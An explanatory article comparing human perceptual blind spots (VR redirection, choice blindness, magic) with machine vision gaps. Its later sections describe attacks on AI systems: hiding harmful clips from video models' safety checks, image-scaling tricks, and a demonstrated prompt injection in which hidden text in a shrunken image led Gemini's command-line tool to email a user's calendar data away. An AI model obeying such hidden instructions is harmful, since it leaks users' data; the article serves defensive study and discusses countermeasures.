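People who trigger human blind spots on purpose include magicians, virtual reality designers, and psychologists who secretly swap what a person has chosen. How often they succeed depends on how much control they have over what people see, where people look and what people think the situation is.

### Walking in circles in virtual reality

A person wearing a virtual-reality headset can explore a virtual building on foot only as far as the real room allows. One remedy, redirected walking, slowly turns the virtual scene as the person walks. The person corrects for the turn and follows a curve while believing that the path is straight. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Langbehn, Steinicke and colleagues, 2018) cites measurements in which people failed to notice this if the curve had a radius of at least 22 metres. But that makes a circle 44 metres across, and most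 users have only a living room. Designers have therefore looked for moments when users won't notice larger changes.

The simplest time to change a virtual scene is when the user's back is turned. Suma, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Change Blindness for Redirection in Virtual Environments*, built a virtual office block with 12 rooms and about 218 square metres of walking space. Users explored it within a real area about 4.3 metres square, a twelfth of the size. In each room they had to walk to a desk and switch on a computer screen. As they reached the desk, the software moved the door behind them to the adjacent wall and turned the corridor outside by 90°. Users therefore left the room in a different direction from the one they had entered by, and each virtual corridor took them once around the edge of the real area.

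Only one of 77 people definitely noticed that the scene had changed (95% interval 0% to 7%). In the second of their two experiments, the researchers tried to make the trick fail by giving some people a much wider field of view and stating in the questionnaire that something in each room had moved while the user's back was turned. One person guessed from this question that the door might have moved, but had thought everything was normal at the time.

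People did sense part of what was happening. On a scale from 0 to 6, those in the first experiment gave an average of 4 to the statement that they felt they were turning in circles, and only 1 to the statement that something had moved. When people in the second experiment sketched one of the offices, 22 of 40 drew the door in its original corner, 14 in the middle of the wall and only one where it had ended up. The sketches fit the "first impressions" account of the door study better than the idea that the new view overwrites the old one.

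The method works only if users visit the rooms in order. Anyone who skips a room and continues along the corridor walks out of the tracked area. In *Redirected Walking in Infinite Virtual Indoor Environment Using Change-blindness*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2022) shift and resize rooms by moving walls that are out of view. This keeps the user's current room inside the real space, no matter how many rooms there are.

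### Turning the view during saccades and blinks

A headset with an eye tracker can also use the much shorter gaps in vision during saccades and blinks. Sun, Patney and colleagues rotated the scene whenever the user's gaze moved faster than 180° a second (*Towards Virtual Reality Infinite Walking*, 2018). In a pilot study with six people, nobody could detect rotation slower than 12.6° a second during these eye movements. This is less than 1° per saccade, but saccades are so frequent that the hidden rotation averaged about 164° over an 80-second task. Together with extra rotation during head movements, this let users explore a virtual room 6.4 metres square inside a real one 3.5 metres square.

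Sun and colleagues then ran two studies with nine people each, and nobody reported noticing any manipulation of the view. With 18 people, the true share who would notice could still be as high as 18%. The researchers also asked only at the end of the session, and people busy searching for objects may have missed or forgotten a slight oddity.

Langbehn and colleagues used a stricter test for blinks. Their participants stood still, blinked deliberately and then had to say which way the view had moved. A shift counted as unnoticeable if fewer than 75% of the answers were right. Sixteen people judged rotations and another 16 judged changes of position. The table also includes an earlier result for saccades by Benjamin Bolte and Markus Lappe, which Langbehn and colleagues cite.

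| What hid the shift | Largest shift that went unnoticed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User's back turned | Door and corridor moved by 90° | Suma and colleagues |
| Saccade | View turned at 12.6° a second | Sun and colleagues |
| Saccade | View turned by 5°, or moved 50 cm forwards or backwards | Bolte and Lappe |
| Blink | View turned by 5.3° to the side, 3.5° in a sideways tilt or 2.1° up or down | Langbehn and colleagues |
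| Blink | View moved by 8.7 cm forwards or backwards, 4.5 cm sideways or 4 cm up or down | Langbehn and colleagues |

It is generous to call shifts at the blink thresholds "unnoticed", because a score of 75% could mean that people saw the shift on half the trials and guessed on the rest. The shifts were harder to detect when people walked. Five experienced users from the laboratory each walked a curved path ten times, blinking twice on each walk when they heard a beep. The software turned the view by 5° during one of the two blinks, and the users picked the right blink in 25 of 50 walks, as expected from guessing.

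Langbehn and colleagues estimated that one such blink every five metres would increase the hidden turning by nearly half. They assumed that walking five metres along a curve with a radius of 22 metres turns a person by 10.4°, but the correct figure is 13°, so the increase is closer to 38%. Their software also counted a blink only after the eyes had been shut for 300 milliseconds, so it would miss many ordinary blinks, which are usually shorter.

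Designers can also try to provoke the eye movements and blinks that hide a change. Sun and colleagues made parts of the scene flicker at the edge of vision to draw the eyes there. In their first study, this produced no more hidden turning than showing no flicker, apparently because people were concentrating on their search. In the second, making the target objects flicker as well as the background produced more turning (167°) than flickering the background alone (145°). Langbehn and colleagues suggest triggering blinks with bright light, a puff of air or a virtual mosquito that flies at the user's eyes.

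### Harmful uses of redirection

In all these studies, the researchers wanted to keep users away from the walls. Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* that the same methods could steer someone into a wall. They consider an attacker who persuades a user to install a malicious app. The app can use the headset's sensors to track the user's movements and the edges of the safe area, and it can disguise an attack as ordinary redirected walking. Consenting to redirection gives users little protection, because they still cannot tell where it is leading them.

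Tseng and colleagues ran two workshops in which eight researchers and designers invented harmful scenarios, and built two demonstration apps by adapting published techniques. The apps show that such attacks would be easy to build, but scenarios invented by eight people cannot show how likely anyone is to carry them out. The closest they describe to a real attack is the "Human Joystick", in which security researchers exploited a software flaw in a commercial headset to alter the virtual boundary that warns users about the edge of the safe area. The researchers could then direct a user to a chosen place without the person knowing.

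### Choice blindness

Virtual reality controls almost everything the user sees, whereas the experimenter in a choice blindness study controls only a single object for a moment. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others, they seemed to accept the photograph and gave reasons for choosing it.

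Later studies extended the result to tastes, smells and moral opinions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes evidence that people come to like the swapped-in option more. If so, a swap could change people's preferences as well as what they receive.

The number of people counted as noticing a swap depends on when researchers measure it. Some studies count only objections made on the spot, while others also ask people at the end whether they noticed any swaps, or which ones. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports immediate and end-of-study figures separately for 87 adolescents, and *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* gives a combined figure for 60 people who each saw neutral and sad faces.

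| Study | Swaps reported at once | Swaps identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces | 13% | – |
| *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness*, adolescents | 10% to 11% | 55% to 58% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, neutral faces | 34% for both together | – |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, sad faces | 18% for both together | – |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 84% |

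Grassi and colleagues tested whether people who don't report a swap have really missed it. In their first experiment, 41 people each made 30 choices between two photographs on a computer, and the software swapped the result in eight of them. The photograph stayed on screen for five seconds before participants had to explain their choice, which gave them time to notice. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet of all 30.

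Participants correctly picked out 115 of the 135 swaps they had let pass without comment. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not ticking everything. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more on swapped trials, including those on which they said nothing.

The sheet alone doesn't show whether participants noticed the swaps during the experiment. They already knew about the swaps and saw both photographs again, so some may have remembered which one they preferred and which one came back, and only then compared the two. However, 30 of the 41 had mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them. Several also said during the experiment that this had happened before, which is hard to explain if they had noticed nothing earlier.

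Ten participants never objected, and eight of them said that they had given reasons for photographs they had not chosen. Nine of the ten said that they took the false results to be part of the experiment. Participants who objected only some of the time often explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Like the pedestrians in the door study, these participants carried on as though nothing had happened, but most of them had noticed the false results.

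The study shows that failing to report a swap is poor evidence of not noticing it, and that the 13% figure understates how many people notice. It does not show that people in 2005 were equally aware, because its design made noticing easier than in the original study, with no sleight of hand and eight swaps instead of three.

Someone who wants to exploit the effect may only need people to stay silent. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap. They became more likely to object as the experiment went on, so a second or third attempt is riskier. Some people were also consistently less likely to object than others. If every swap had the same 44% chance of going unreported, only about one person in 800 would have stayed silent through all eight, but a quarter of the participants did.

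### Misdirection in magic

Magicians often perform the secret move in plain sight. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026) reviews 55 experiments that used magic tricks, including 17 on attention and misdirection. Most of those 17 used filmed tricks, and many recorded viewers' eye movements.

The psychologist and magician Gustav Kuhn and his colleague Benjamin Tatler were among the first to run such a study. *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic* describes how Kuhn made a cigarette and a lighter vanish while a tracker followed the spectators' eyes. He visibly dropped the cigarette into his lap, so anyone attending to the right place should have seen how the trick worked. In a later trick with a lighter, most viewers did not see it fall.

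The magician's gaze draws the spectators' eyes and makes them less likely to detect the move. But De Lucas and Duñabeitia conclude that the direction of gaze cannot fully explain who misses it. Covert attention, which people can shift without moving their eyes, also matters. In one experiment, viewers who detected the move began turning their eyes towards its location much earlier than those who missed it, which suggests that their attention had moved there before their gaze did. People can also look at something without attending to it, as with the radiologists who looked directly at a gorilla and did not report it.

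In *Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014), a coin seems to vanish from beneath one napkin and reappear under another. Many viewers missed it moving between them, although it was in full view for about 550 milliseconds, several times longer than a saccade or a normal blink. In *Magic and Misdirection*, Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016) showed 120 people a version of the cups-and-balls trick with different kinds of misdirection. Every kind, including social cues alone, made people more likely to miss the method, though their eye movements differed greatly. Eye tracking alone would therefore not show whether a spectator had seen through the trick.

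Magicians are skilled at exploiting human blind spots, but De Lucas and Duñabeitia found no clear support for the idea that magicians have privileged knowledge of how the mind works. Magicians may have developed reliable methods by trying them on audiences.

### What an exploiter must control, and what defeats it

Redirection in virtual reality depends mostly on timing. The software has to make the change while the user cannot see it, so it either tracks the eyes or gives the user a reason to turn away, as the computer screens did. Choice blindness requires control of the object between the choice and its return, and a setting where objecting seems pointless or awkward. Magicians mainly control attention and expectation.

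Forewarning is most effective against misdirection. In an early experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe, viewers who knew the method detected the move significantly more often and directed their gaze closer to it. Forewarning helped much less against small shifts during blinks. Langbehn's participants knew that the view would move, and most tried to fix on a landmark and compare its position before and after. Their vigilance limited how large the shift could be, since all three people in a preliminary test easily detected one of 15°.

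A second look helps only if the observer has something to compare it with. Everyone in Suma's virtual offices saw the door again on the way out, but almost nobody realised that it had moved. By contrast, a spectator who rewatches a recording of a magic trick can look at the magician's lap.

A recorded comparison doesn't rely on the observer's memory, so it should reveal the manipulation in all three cases. The sheet of photograph pairs did so for choice blindness, and a plot of the user's real path beside the virtual one immediately reveals redirected walking. But the record is useful only if the exploiter cannot alter it. In the Human Joystick attack, the attackers controlled the boundary that should have warned the user, so the user would have had to take off the headset or ask someone else in the room to check their position.

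## Frames, pixels and moments that machine vision skips

Anyone who wants to hide a change from a person has to time it to a blink or an eye movement, or make the person look elsewhere. Machine vision systems skip much more of a scene, and their designers largely decide in advance which parts. A video model receives only a few of the frames, many systems shrink images before passing them to the model, and an agent that works from screenshots usually gets no new input while it computes its next action.

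### Frames that a video model never receives

Suppose a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames of a two-minute video, including the first and the last, so the frames are 8 seconds apart. A 4-second clip that starts at second 9 ends before the next frame at second 16, so the model receives none of it. If the clip starts at second 14, it appears in one frame. At 30 frames a second, the video has 3,600 frames, and the model receives fewer than one in 200 of them.

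Many models have limits of this kind. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists three that accept 8, 20 and 32 frames per clip. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether someone could hide harmful material from such models while keeping it obvious to people. They inserted clips of violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos in three ways:

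- They replaced 4 seconds of the video, at a random point, with the clip.
- They played the clip in the bottom-right corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's width and height.
- They blended the clip into every frame at 50% opacity.

They then asked five models a direct question, such as "Does this video contain violence?", and counted how often each model answered no. The table gives this omission rate, averaged over the three types of content.

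| Model | 4-second clip | Clip in the corner | Blended clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The rate exceeded 90% in 31 of the 45 combinations of model, method and content, and the lowest was 41%. Whoever inserts the clip doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of which frames it samples. Cao and colleagues used only ten harmful clips for each type of content, so the exact rates may depend heavily on those clips.

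Cao and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can leave out harmful scenes, but they tested models with a question that named what to look for, so a narrow task cannot explain the omissions. A general tendency to answer no could explain some of them, though not all. LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B answered no for every 4-second clip and every blended clip, but it detected 59% of the pornographic clips shown in the corner.

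### Why sampling alone cannot explain the omissions

If frames are T seconds apart, an event lasting d seconds (up to T) has a 1 − d/T chance of missing them all. For a 4-second clip, this gives:

| Length of video | Frames sampled | Time between frames | Chance that the clip misses every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16 | 4 seconds | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 16 | 8 seconds | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 16 | 40 seconds | 90% |
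| 1 hour | 32 | 116 seconds | 97% |

In an hour-long video, sampling alone would hide almost every clip. But the examples that Cao and colleagues show last about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. At that length, a model that reported every clip it received would omit roughly 50% of the clips, while the five models omitted 97% on average. If half of the clips appeared in a sampled frame, the models detected only about one in 15 of those.

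Some models may have received even more of the clips. Cao and colleagues list LLaVA-Video as sampling one frame a second. If it did so in the test, it received about four frames of each clip. It still answered "no" 95% of the time.

In a simulation, Cao and colleagues inserted segments of various lengths at random places in a 2,000-frame video. With 16 sampled frames, any segment shorter than 6% of the video appeared in at most one of them. They argue that a single frame among 16 contributes too little to affect the answer. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames, not their number. If so, denser sampling would not help, because it would add harmful and harmless frames in the same proportion.

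Dilution among harmless frames could explain why models overlook a 4-second clip, but not why they omitted 71% to 100% of clips placed in the corner or blended into the picture, because those clips appeared in every frame.

### Material that arrives but does not reach the answer

Token compression may explain why models omit clips in the corner. To save computation, many video models merge neighbouring visual tokens, for example by averaging a 14 × 14 grid down to 7 × 7. The clip covers 4% of the frame, or about 8 of the 196 original tokens. After compression, it covers about 2 of 49, and tokens at its edge mix the clip with the harmless picture around it.

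The effect of size fits this explanation. When Cao and colleagues enlarged the clip, LLaVA-Video 7B began to detect violence and pornography once the clip's sides exceeded 20% of the frame's. Its omission rate fell below 20% only when the sides reached 50%, which is a quarter of the frame's area. But a larger clip is easier to recognise for other reasons too. The omission rate for crime also fluctuated as the clip grew from 60% of the frame's width to its full width, even though a clip that fills the frame cannot be lost as a small detail.

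Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested this more directly by removing the compression stage. They concluded that this stage discards the harmful evidence when it is present in every frame. Some of them also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not independent confirmation.

Cao and colleagues also argue that the language model underuses the visual evidence it receives. They compared LLaVA-Video 7B with a probe of its image encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos for each type of content. Both recognised the harmless videos well, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones. Since the two received the same input, sampling cannot explain the difference.

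The comparison does not show where the evidence was lost, because compression takes place between the encoder and the language model. The blended clips are better evidence that the models make weak use of visual information. These clips fill the whole frame, so averaging neighbouring tokens should affect them little, but the models still omitted at least 76% of them. Raising the opacity from 30% to 70% made little difference for three of the five models. But superimposed scenes are an unusual input, and the models may have misread them.

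A model that answered yes had not necessarily recognised the clip. When a model detected something, Cao and colleagues asked it for the time, place and content of the harmful scene, and they published nine examples. None of the nine gave the right time range, and one placed a theft at 59 minutes in a video less than two minutes long. Some descriptions matched harmless parts of the original video, so a few of the correct answers may have been lucky, and the omission rate may understate how often models miss the harmful scene.

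### What would close the gaps between frames

To guarantee that a 4-second event appears in at least one frame, a model must sample a frame at least every 4 seconds. For an hour-long video, that means 901 frames. Under the 14,336-token limit of one *TimeLens* set-up, each frame would get only about 16 tokens. Sampling this often would therefore reduce the detail within each frame, making small objects easier to miss.

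Choosing frames more cleverly has not solved the problem so far. ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, but it still omitted 98% of the 4-second clips. Other methods pick the frames that seem most relevant to the user's question. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* describes an attack that adds a faint texture to the inserted clip so that these methods are less likely to select it.

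Zhu and colleagues tested 11 defences in 825 combinations of model, defence, attack and content. Most were developed against adversarial examples and clean up or repair the pixels of frames the model has already sampled. Detection rates were zero or in single digits in the great majority of cases, and the choice of defence mattered less than the model, the attack or the type of content. This is unsurprising, since no filter can restore a frame it never received, and a clear picture in the corner is not noise that a filter would remove. One defence uses the motion between neighbouring frames, but frames several seconds apart show no continuous motion.

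Cao and colleagues suggest running an image model on individual frames before the video model sees them. Harmless frames would then not dilute a harmful one, and image models usually compress tokens less. But this would take extra computation, and they did not test the idea.

These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, even in the study by Zhu and colleagues, which appeared in September 2026. Cao and colleagues also left out models too large for their two graphics cards. The omission rates may therefore not apply to today's strongest models, although any system that samples sparsely will miss some short events.

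Saccades are the closest human equivalent of the gaps between frames, but they are far too short to hide a 4-second clip. When people miss something for that long, as in the gorilla experiment, the light has reached their eyes and the failure happens later in processing. The omitted clips in the corner are more like those cases than like changes during a saccade.

### Patterns that appear when an image shrinks

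Shrinking a picture can change what it shows. The grid below is a 4 × 4 pixel picture in which 100 is white and 0 is black.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Row 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Row 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Row 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The simplest way to halve the width and height of a 4 × 4 picture is to keep one pixel from each 2 × 2 block. In this example, the picture is white (100) except for two black pixels (0), at the top left of its top-left and bottom-right blocks. If the software keeps the top-left pixel of each block, the result is a checkerboard, with 0 and 100 in the top row and 100 and 0 in the bottom row. The other 12 pixels don't affect the result.

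The more software shrinks an image, the fewer of its pixels an attacker has to alter to hide another picture in it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) gives the example of a 3744 × 6660-pixel photograph of a sloth that turns into a shark when software shrinks it to 299 × 299. The small picture has one pixel for every 279 in the large one, so altering about 0.4% of the large picture's pixels is enough to determine the whole small one. At many intermediate sizes, little or nothing of the shark appears, so a person who zooms out may never see it.

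This is deliberate aliasing, in which sampling a signal too sparsely produces false patterns. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, compares it to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by sampling it at intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the samples are taken, the copy can look completely different from the original.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the principle with a grid like the one above. Xiao and colleagues developed it into an attack on widely used scaling methods in 2019. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes their example, in which a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when it is shrunk.

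The underlying cause is that scaling methods weight pixels unequally, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. More elaborate methods blend several pixels, but often a fixed number, however large the original picture is. The table shows the effect on the sloth photograph if the software does not smooth it first.

| Method | Pixels used for each new pixel | Share of the original |
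|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.4% |
| Bilinear | 4 | 1.4% |
| Bicubic | 16 | 5.7% |
| Area averaging | All | 100% |

The attack doesn't depend on how a network learns or classifies, because it takes effect before the network receives the picture. Quiring, Müller and Rieck note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) that it would work even on a network that resisted all adversarial examples. A classifier that labels the shrunken sheep picture "wolf" is right about the picture it received. The same trick can hide tampering with training data, since anyone who inspects the full-size pictures sees nothing wrong.

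### Hidden instructions in production systems

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the work by Quiring and colleagues, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said that no real attacks had been reported. Older classifiers were the main target at the time, and the likely harm was a wrong label. The harm can be greater when a model reads text in images and can act on a user's behalf.

In 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model processes. It used pictures that looked harmless at full size but displayed readable text when shrunk. When a user gave one to Google's Gemini command-line tool, the model followed the hidden text and sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack also worked on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the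 AI service Genspark.

Trail of Bits doesn't say how often the attacks succeeded. It demonstrated them on its own accounts and devices, so they are not evidence of real thefts. The calendar attack also relied on a setting that approved every action by a connected service without asking the user, which allowed the false instruction in the hidden text to do damage.

Users had little chance of spotting the problem, because the command-line tool showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture instead of the shrunken one that the model received. The attackers had to work out which scaling method each product used, because different software libraries implement the same method differently.

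### Smoothing, detection and previews

The most direct defence is to use every pixel when shrinking the picture. Averaging each block of the 4 × 4 grid gives 75 and 100 in the top row and 100 and 75 in the bottom row, a barely visible pattern instead of a checkerboard. To get a black pixel in the result, an attacker would have to blacken a whole block, which people would see in the original. Smoothing the picture first has a similar effect, because it spreads each altered pixel into its neighbours.

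Quiring and colleagues claim that their defence prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who adapted to it. Trail of Bits considers it unwise to rely on finding the least vulnerable scaling method, because implementations vary so much and so many other methods exist. These positions are compatible, because averaging every pixel removes the weakness, but an operator still has to check that the software does this wherever it shrinks a picture.

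A system can also look for signs of tampering. *Decamouflage* (2020) proposes enlarging the shrunken picture again and comparing it with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back somewhat blurred, while the sheep picture comes back as a wolf. Quiring, Müller and Rieck report that their detection methods reliably catch attacks that replace the entire shrunken picture, even when the attacker adapts, and perform well against attacks that alter only a small part of it.

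For systems that take instructions, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that no shrinking is necessary. If the system must shrink a picture, it should show the user the version the model receives. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, which may not happen when an agent collects pictures from the web by itself. Requiring the user to confirm any sensitive action before it happens protects against hidden text, however the text gets past the user.

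Shrinking an image and viewing it in peripheral vision both lose detail, but peripheral vision combines signals over a region, much as averaging does. Human metamers, which are different images that look the same to people, still have to match in properties such as the average brightness of each region. For a system that keeps one pixel in 279, any two photographs that agree on those pixels are metamers, even if one shows a sloth and the other a shark. People can also move their eyes to see a coarse area in more detail, whereas a classifier cannot recover the pixels the software discarded.

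### Acting on an old screenshot

Suppose an agent has to click a "Continue" button. The software captures the screen, and the model takes six seconds to produce the coordinates. After two seconds, a notice loads at the top of the page and pushes the button down. The click lands on the notice, even though the coordinates were correct for the captured screen.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this observation-to-action gap while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operated a virtual desktop computer. Over ten tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average is wide, from about 4 to 9 seconds. In a later experiment with the same model, the gap averaged 4.06 seconds, so it depends on the task as well as the model and the hardware.

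Web pages change by themselves often enough to cause errors without an attacker. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the home page of *Forbes*, where an advertisement can load over the spot that an agent is about to click. They tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites, which changed in three ways:

- The layout changed, for example when a subscription notice covered a link.
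- A value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy at $600 or less.
- Something expired, such as a login code.

All ten agents failed on changed values and expired items, and seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three handled layout changes because they identify a button by its place in the page's underlying code rather than its position on the screen. If the button moves, they still click it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails harmlessly.

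Xu examined deliberate attacks by someone who can already run programs on the same desktop. In one, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button a second after the screenshot. All 45 of Claude's clicks landed on the window. OpenAI's GPT-4o clicked on it 58% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus never did, because Xu had positioned it for Claude's clicks and the other models aimed slightly lower. Xu expects moving the window would restore the effect, but did not report testing this.

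The success rates make these attacks seem more alarming than they are. Someone who can run programs in the user's session can often do similar harm without an agent. The experiment also triggered each change exactly one second after the screenshot, whereas a real attacker would have to find out when the agent took it. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, assume only that the agent visits a page the attacker controls, which can schedule its own changes.

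### Checking again before the click

A simple remedy is to look again just before acting. Xu's version takes a new screenshot, compares it with the old one both around the planned click and across the whole screen, and checks for new windows. If anything has changed by more than a small amount, the software cancels the action. The check takes less than a tenth of a second and in effect gives the agent the transient that still captures lack.

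The check stopped all 180 attacks that changed the screen, including every raised window, but it caught only one of 45 attacks that placed a fully transparent layer over the web page. The layer redirected the click without changing any pixels, and Xu attributes the one detection to an unrelated flicker in the browser.

In 30 trials without an attack, the check never raised a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11%. The tests also used a quiet desktop. The check cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels change outside the area around the click. On a standard 1920 × 1080 screen, that is a square about 64 pixels wide, so a moving advertisement or a video could keep blocking the agent.

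Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's code and layout instead of its appearance. Without protection, the agent they tested failed in all 14 cases. Adding a warning about page updates to its instructions made no difference, because the agent still acted on an old view of the page. With the monitor, it failed in none, over ten runs of each case. The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, whereas planning took around ten seconds. Because the monitor follows changes to the page's code, it might also detect Xu's transparent layer, though neither study tested that.

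Both checks prevent errors by cancelling the action, which leaves the task unfinished. If a login code expires while the model is computing, the agent has to start again and may be too late again. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can trigger unnecessary cancellations.

### Live screens and paused screens

Tests of agents often pause the screen while the model computes, or never check whether an action came too late. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured how much difference this makes on five simple tasks. They compared three conditions:

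- In Paused, the task waits for the agent.
- In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as it would from a live screen, but an action that was right for the original screen still counts.
- In Live, the action has to be right when it arrives.

One agent succeeded 96% of the time in Replay but only 29% in Live. The screenshots were the same in both, so the changing pictures had not confused it.

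Slowness caused only some of the failures. In one task, Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.3 seconds to click a notification that vanished after four seconds. In another, it met the deadline but clicked where a moving balloon had been. Chen and Wang tried three ways of handling changes that happen while the model is still computing. The table shows how many of 100 trials succeeded.

| Change during computation | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the position or text |
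|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again works if the screen changes once and then stays still. If the screen keeps changing, the extra delay can make the agent miss a target that its original aim would have hit, as happened with the slower balloon. Updating the position took about a thousandth of a second, while running the model again added up to 6.1 seconds.

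Chen and Wang wrote a separate update procedure for each task, such as locating the balloon in the newest screenshot, so the update is not a general solution. It also cannot correct the choice of action, so when a simulated trading signal switched from buy to sell, the agent needed to make a new decision.

Faster software also helps. Chen and Wang's own control system responded 85.5% faster than an existing one running the same 27-billion-parameter model. With an 8-second deadline, it succeeded every time, while the other system never did. The tests used a single processor, small models and simple tasks, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to commercial agents.

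The gap Xu measured is roughly 90 to 330 times as long as a saccade, so a web page has several seconds to change without an agent seeing it. Even the 0.13 seconds left after Jiang's check is about the length of a blink.

One interpretation of the blanking effect is that the visual system assumes the world stays still during a saccade, and an agent that clicks on old coordinates relies on the same assumption. But a person normally gets a fresh view before their hand reaches the button, whereas an unprotected agent captures the screen only after it acts.

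Jiang and colleagues state that people easily notice and avoid a late-loading advertisement, but they did not test this. A sudden overlay produces a visible transient unless it appears during a blink. Yet Xu cites phone attacks in which overlays tricked people into granting permissions they never meant to give.

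## Image changes that models receive but do not use

An agent that clicks on an outdated position never received the new view of the screen. Models can also receive a changed picture and wrongly give the same answer as before, which is the closest machine counterpart of change blindness. Some networks compute the same internal numbers for the original and changed pictures, while others compute different numbers that do not affect the answer.

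### Different pictures with the same internal representation

An image classifier has to discard most of its input. A 224 × 224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers, and a classifier with 1,000 categories reduces them to 1,000 scores, so a vast number of pictures can produce the same scores. This is harmless if those pictures all show the same kind of thing.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) worked with two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. For almost any image, they could alter the content that determines its category without changing the network's hidden activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. The original and altered images are metamers for that network, although a person can see at once that they differ. Later layers cannot recover the difference because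 they start from the same numbers.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error in training. The loss for a picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct category. If a few cues are enough to bring p to 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, and training does little to make the network use any other cue. Changes to the unused cues then do not affect its answer.

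*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) presents a method for finding such pictures step by step. It starts from a source picture, such as a dog, and moves towards a target picture, such as a truck, without letting the model's confidence in "dog" fall. Let Δ be the difference between the target and the current picture, and let g be the gradient, the direction in pixel space that changes the confidence fastest. Each step removes from Δ the part that lies along g and moves a little way along the remainder:

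Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·g / g·g) g

If a classifier's score is the total brightness of two pixels, its gradient is g = (1, 1). For a source image (50, 50) and a target (90, 10), the difference is Δ = (40, −40), so Δ·g = 0. Because Δ has no component along g to remove, the method can move straight to the target without changing the score. In a real network the gradient changes along the path, so the method has to recalculate it at every step.

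With common vision models, these paths led from the source picture to pictures of arbitrary other categories while the model's confidence in the original category stayed high. Confidence also stayed high at every point on the straight line between the two pictures. A model could therefore keep answering "dog" throughout a film that slowly faded from the dog to something people would call a truck.

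The picture at the end of the path also illustrates the opposite error, in which a tiny change alters the label. The model ignores the large difference between this picture and the dog, so it gives both the same label. Yet it gives a different label to an ordinary photograph of a truck that looks almost the same as this picture.

### Training that makes a model ignore too much

A common defence against tiny alterations is to train a classifier to give the same answer for every picture within a set distance of each training picture. The distance depends only on pixel values, not on what the picture shows. Closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 changes only a few pixels but turns it into an 8, while moving the 3 sideways changes many more pixels and leaves it a 3.

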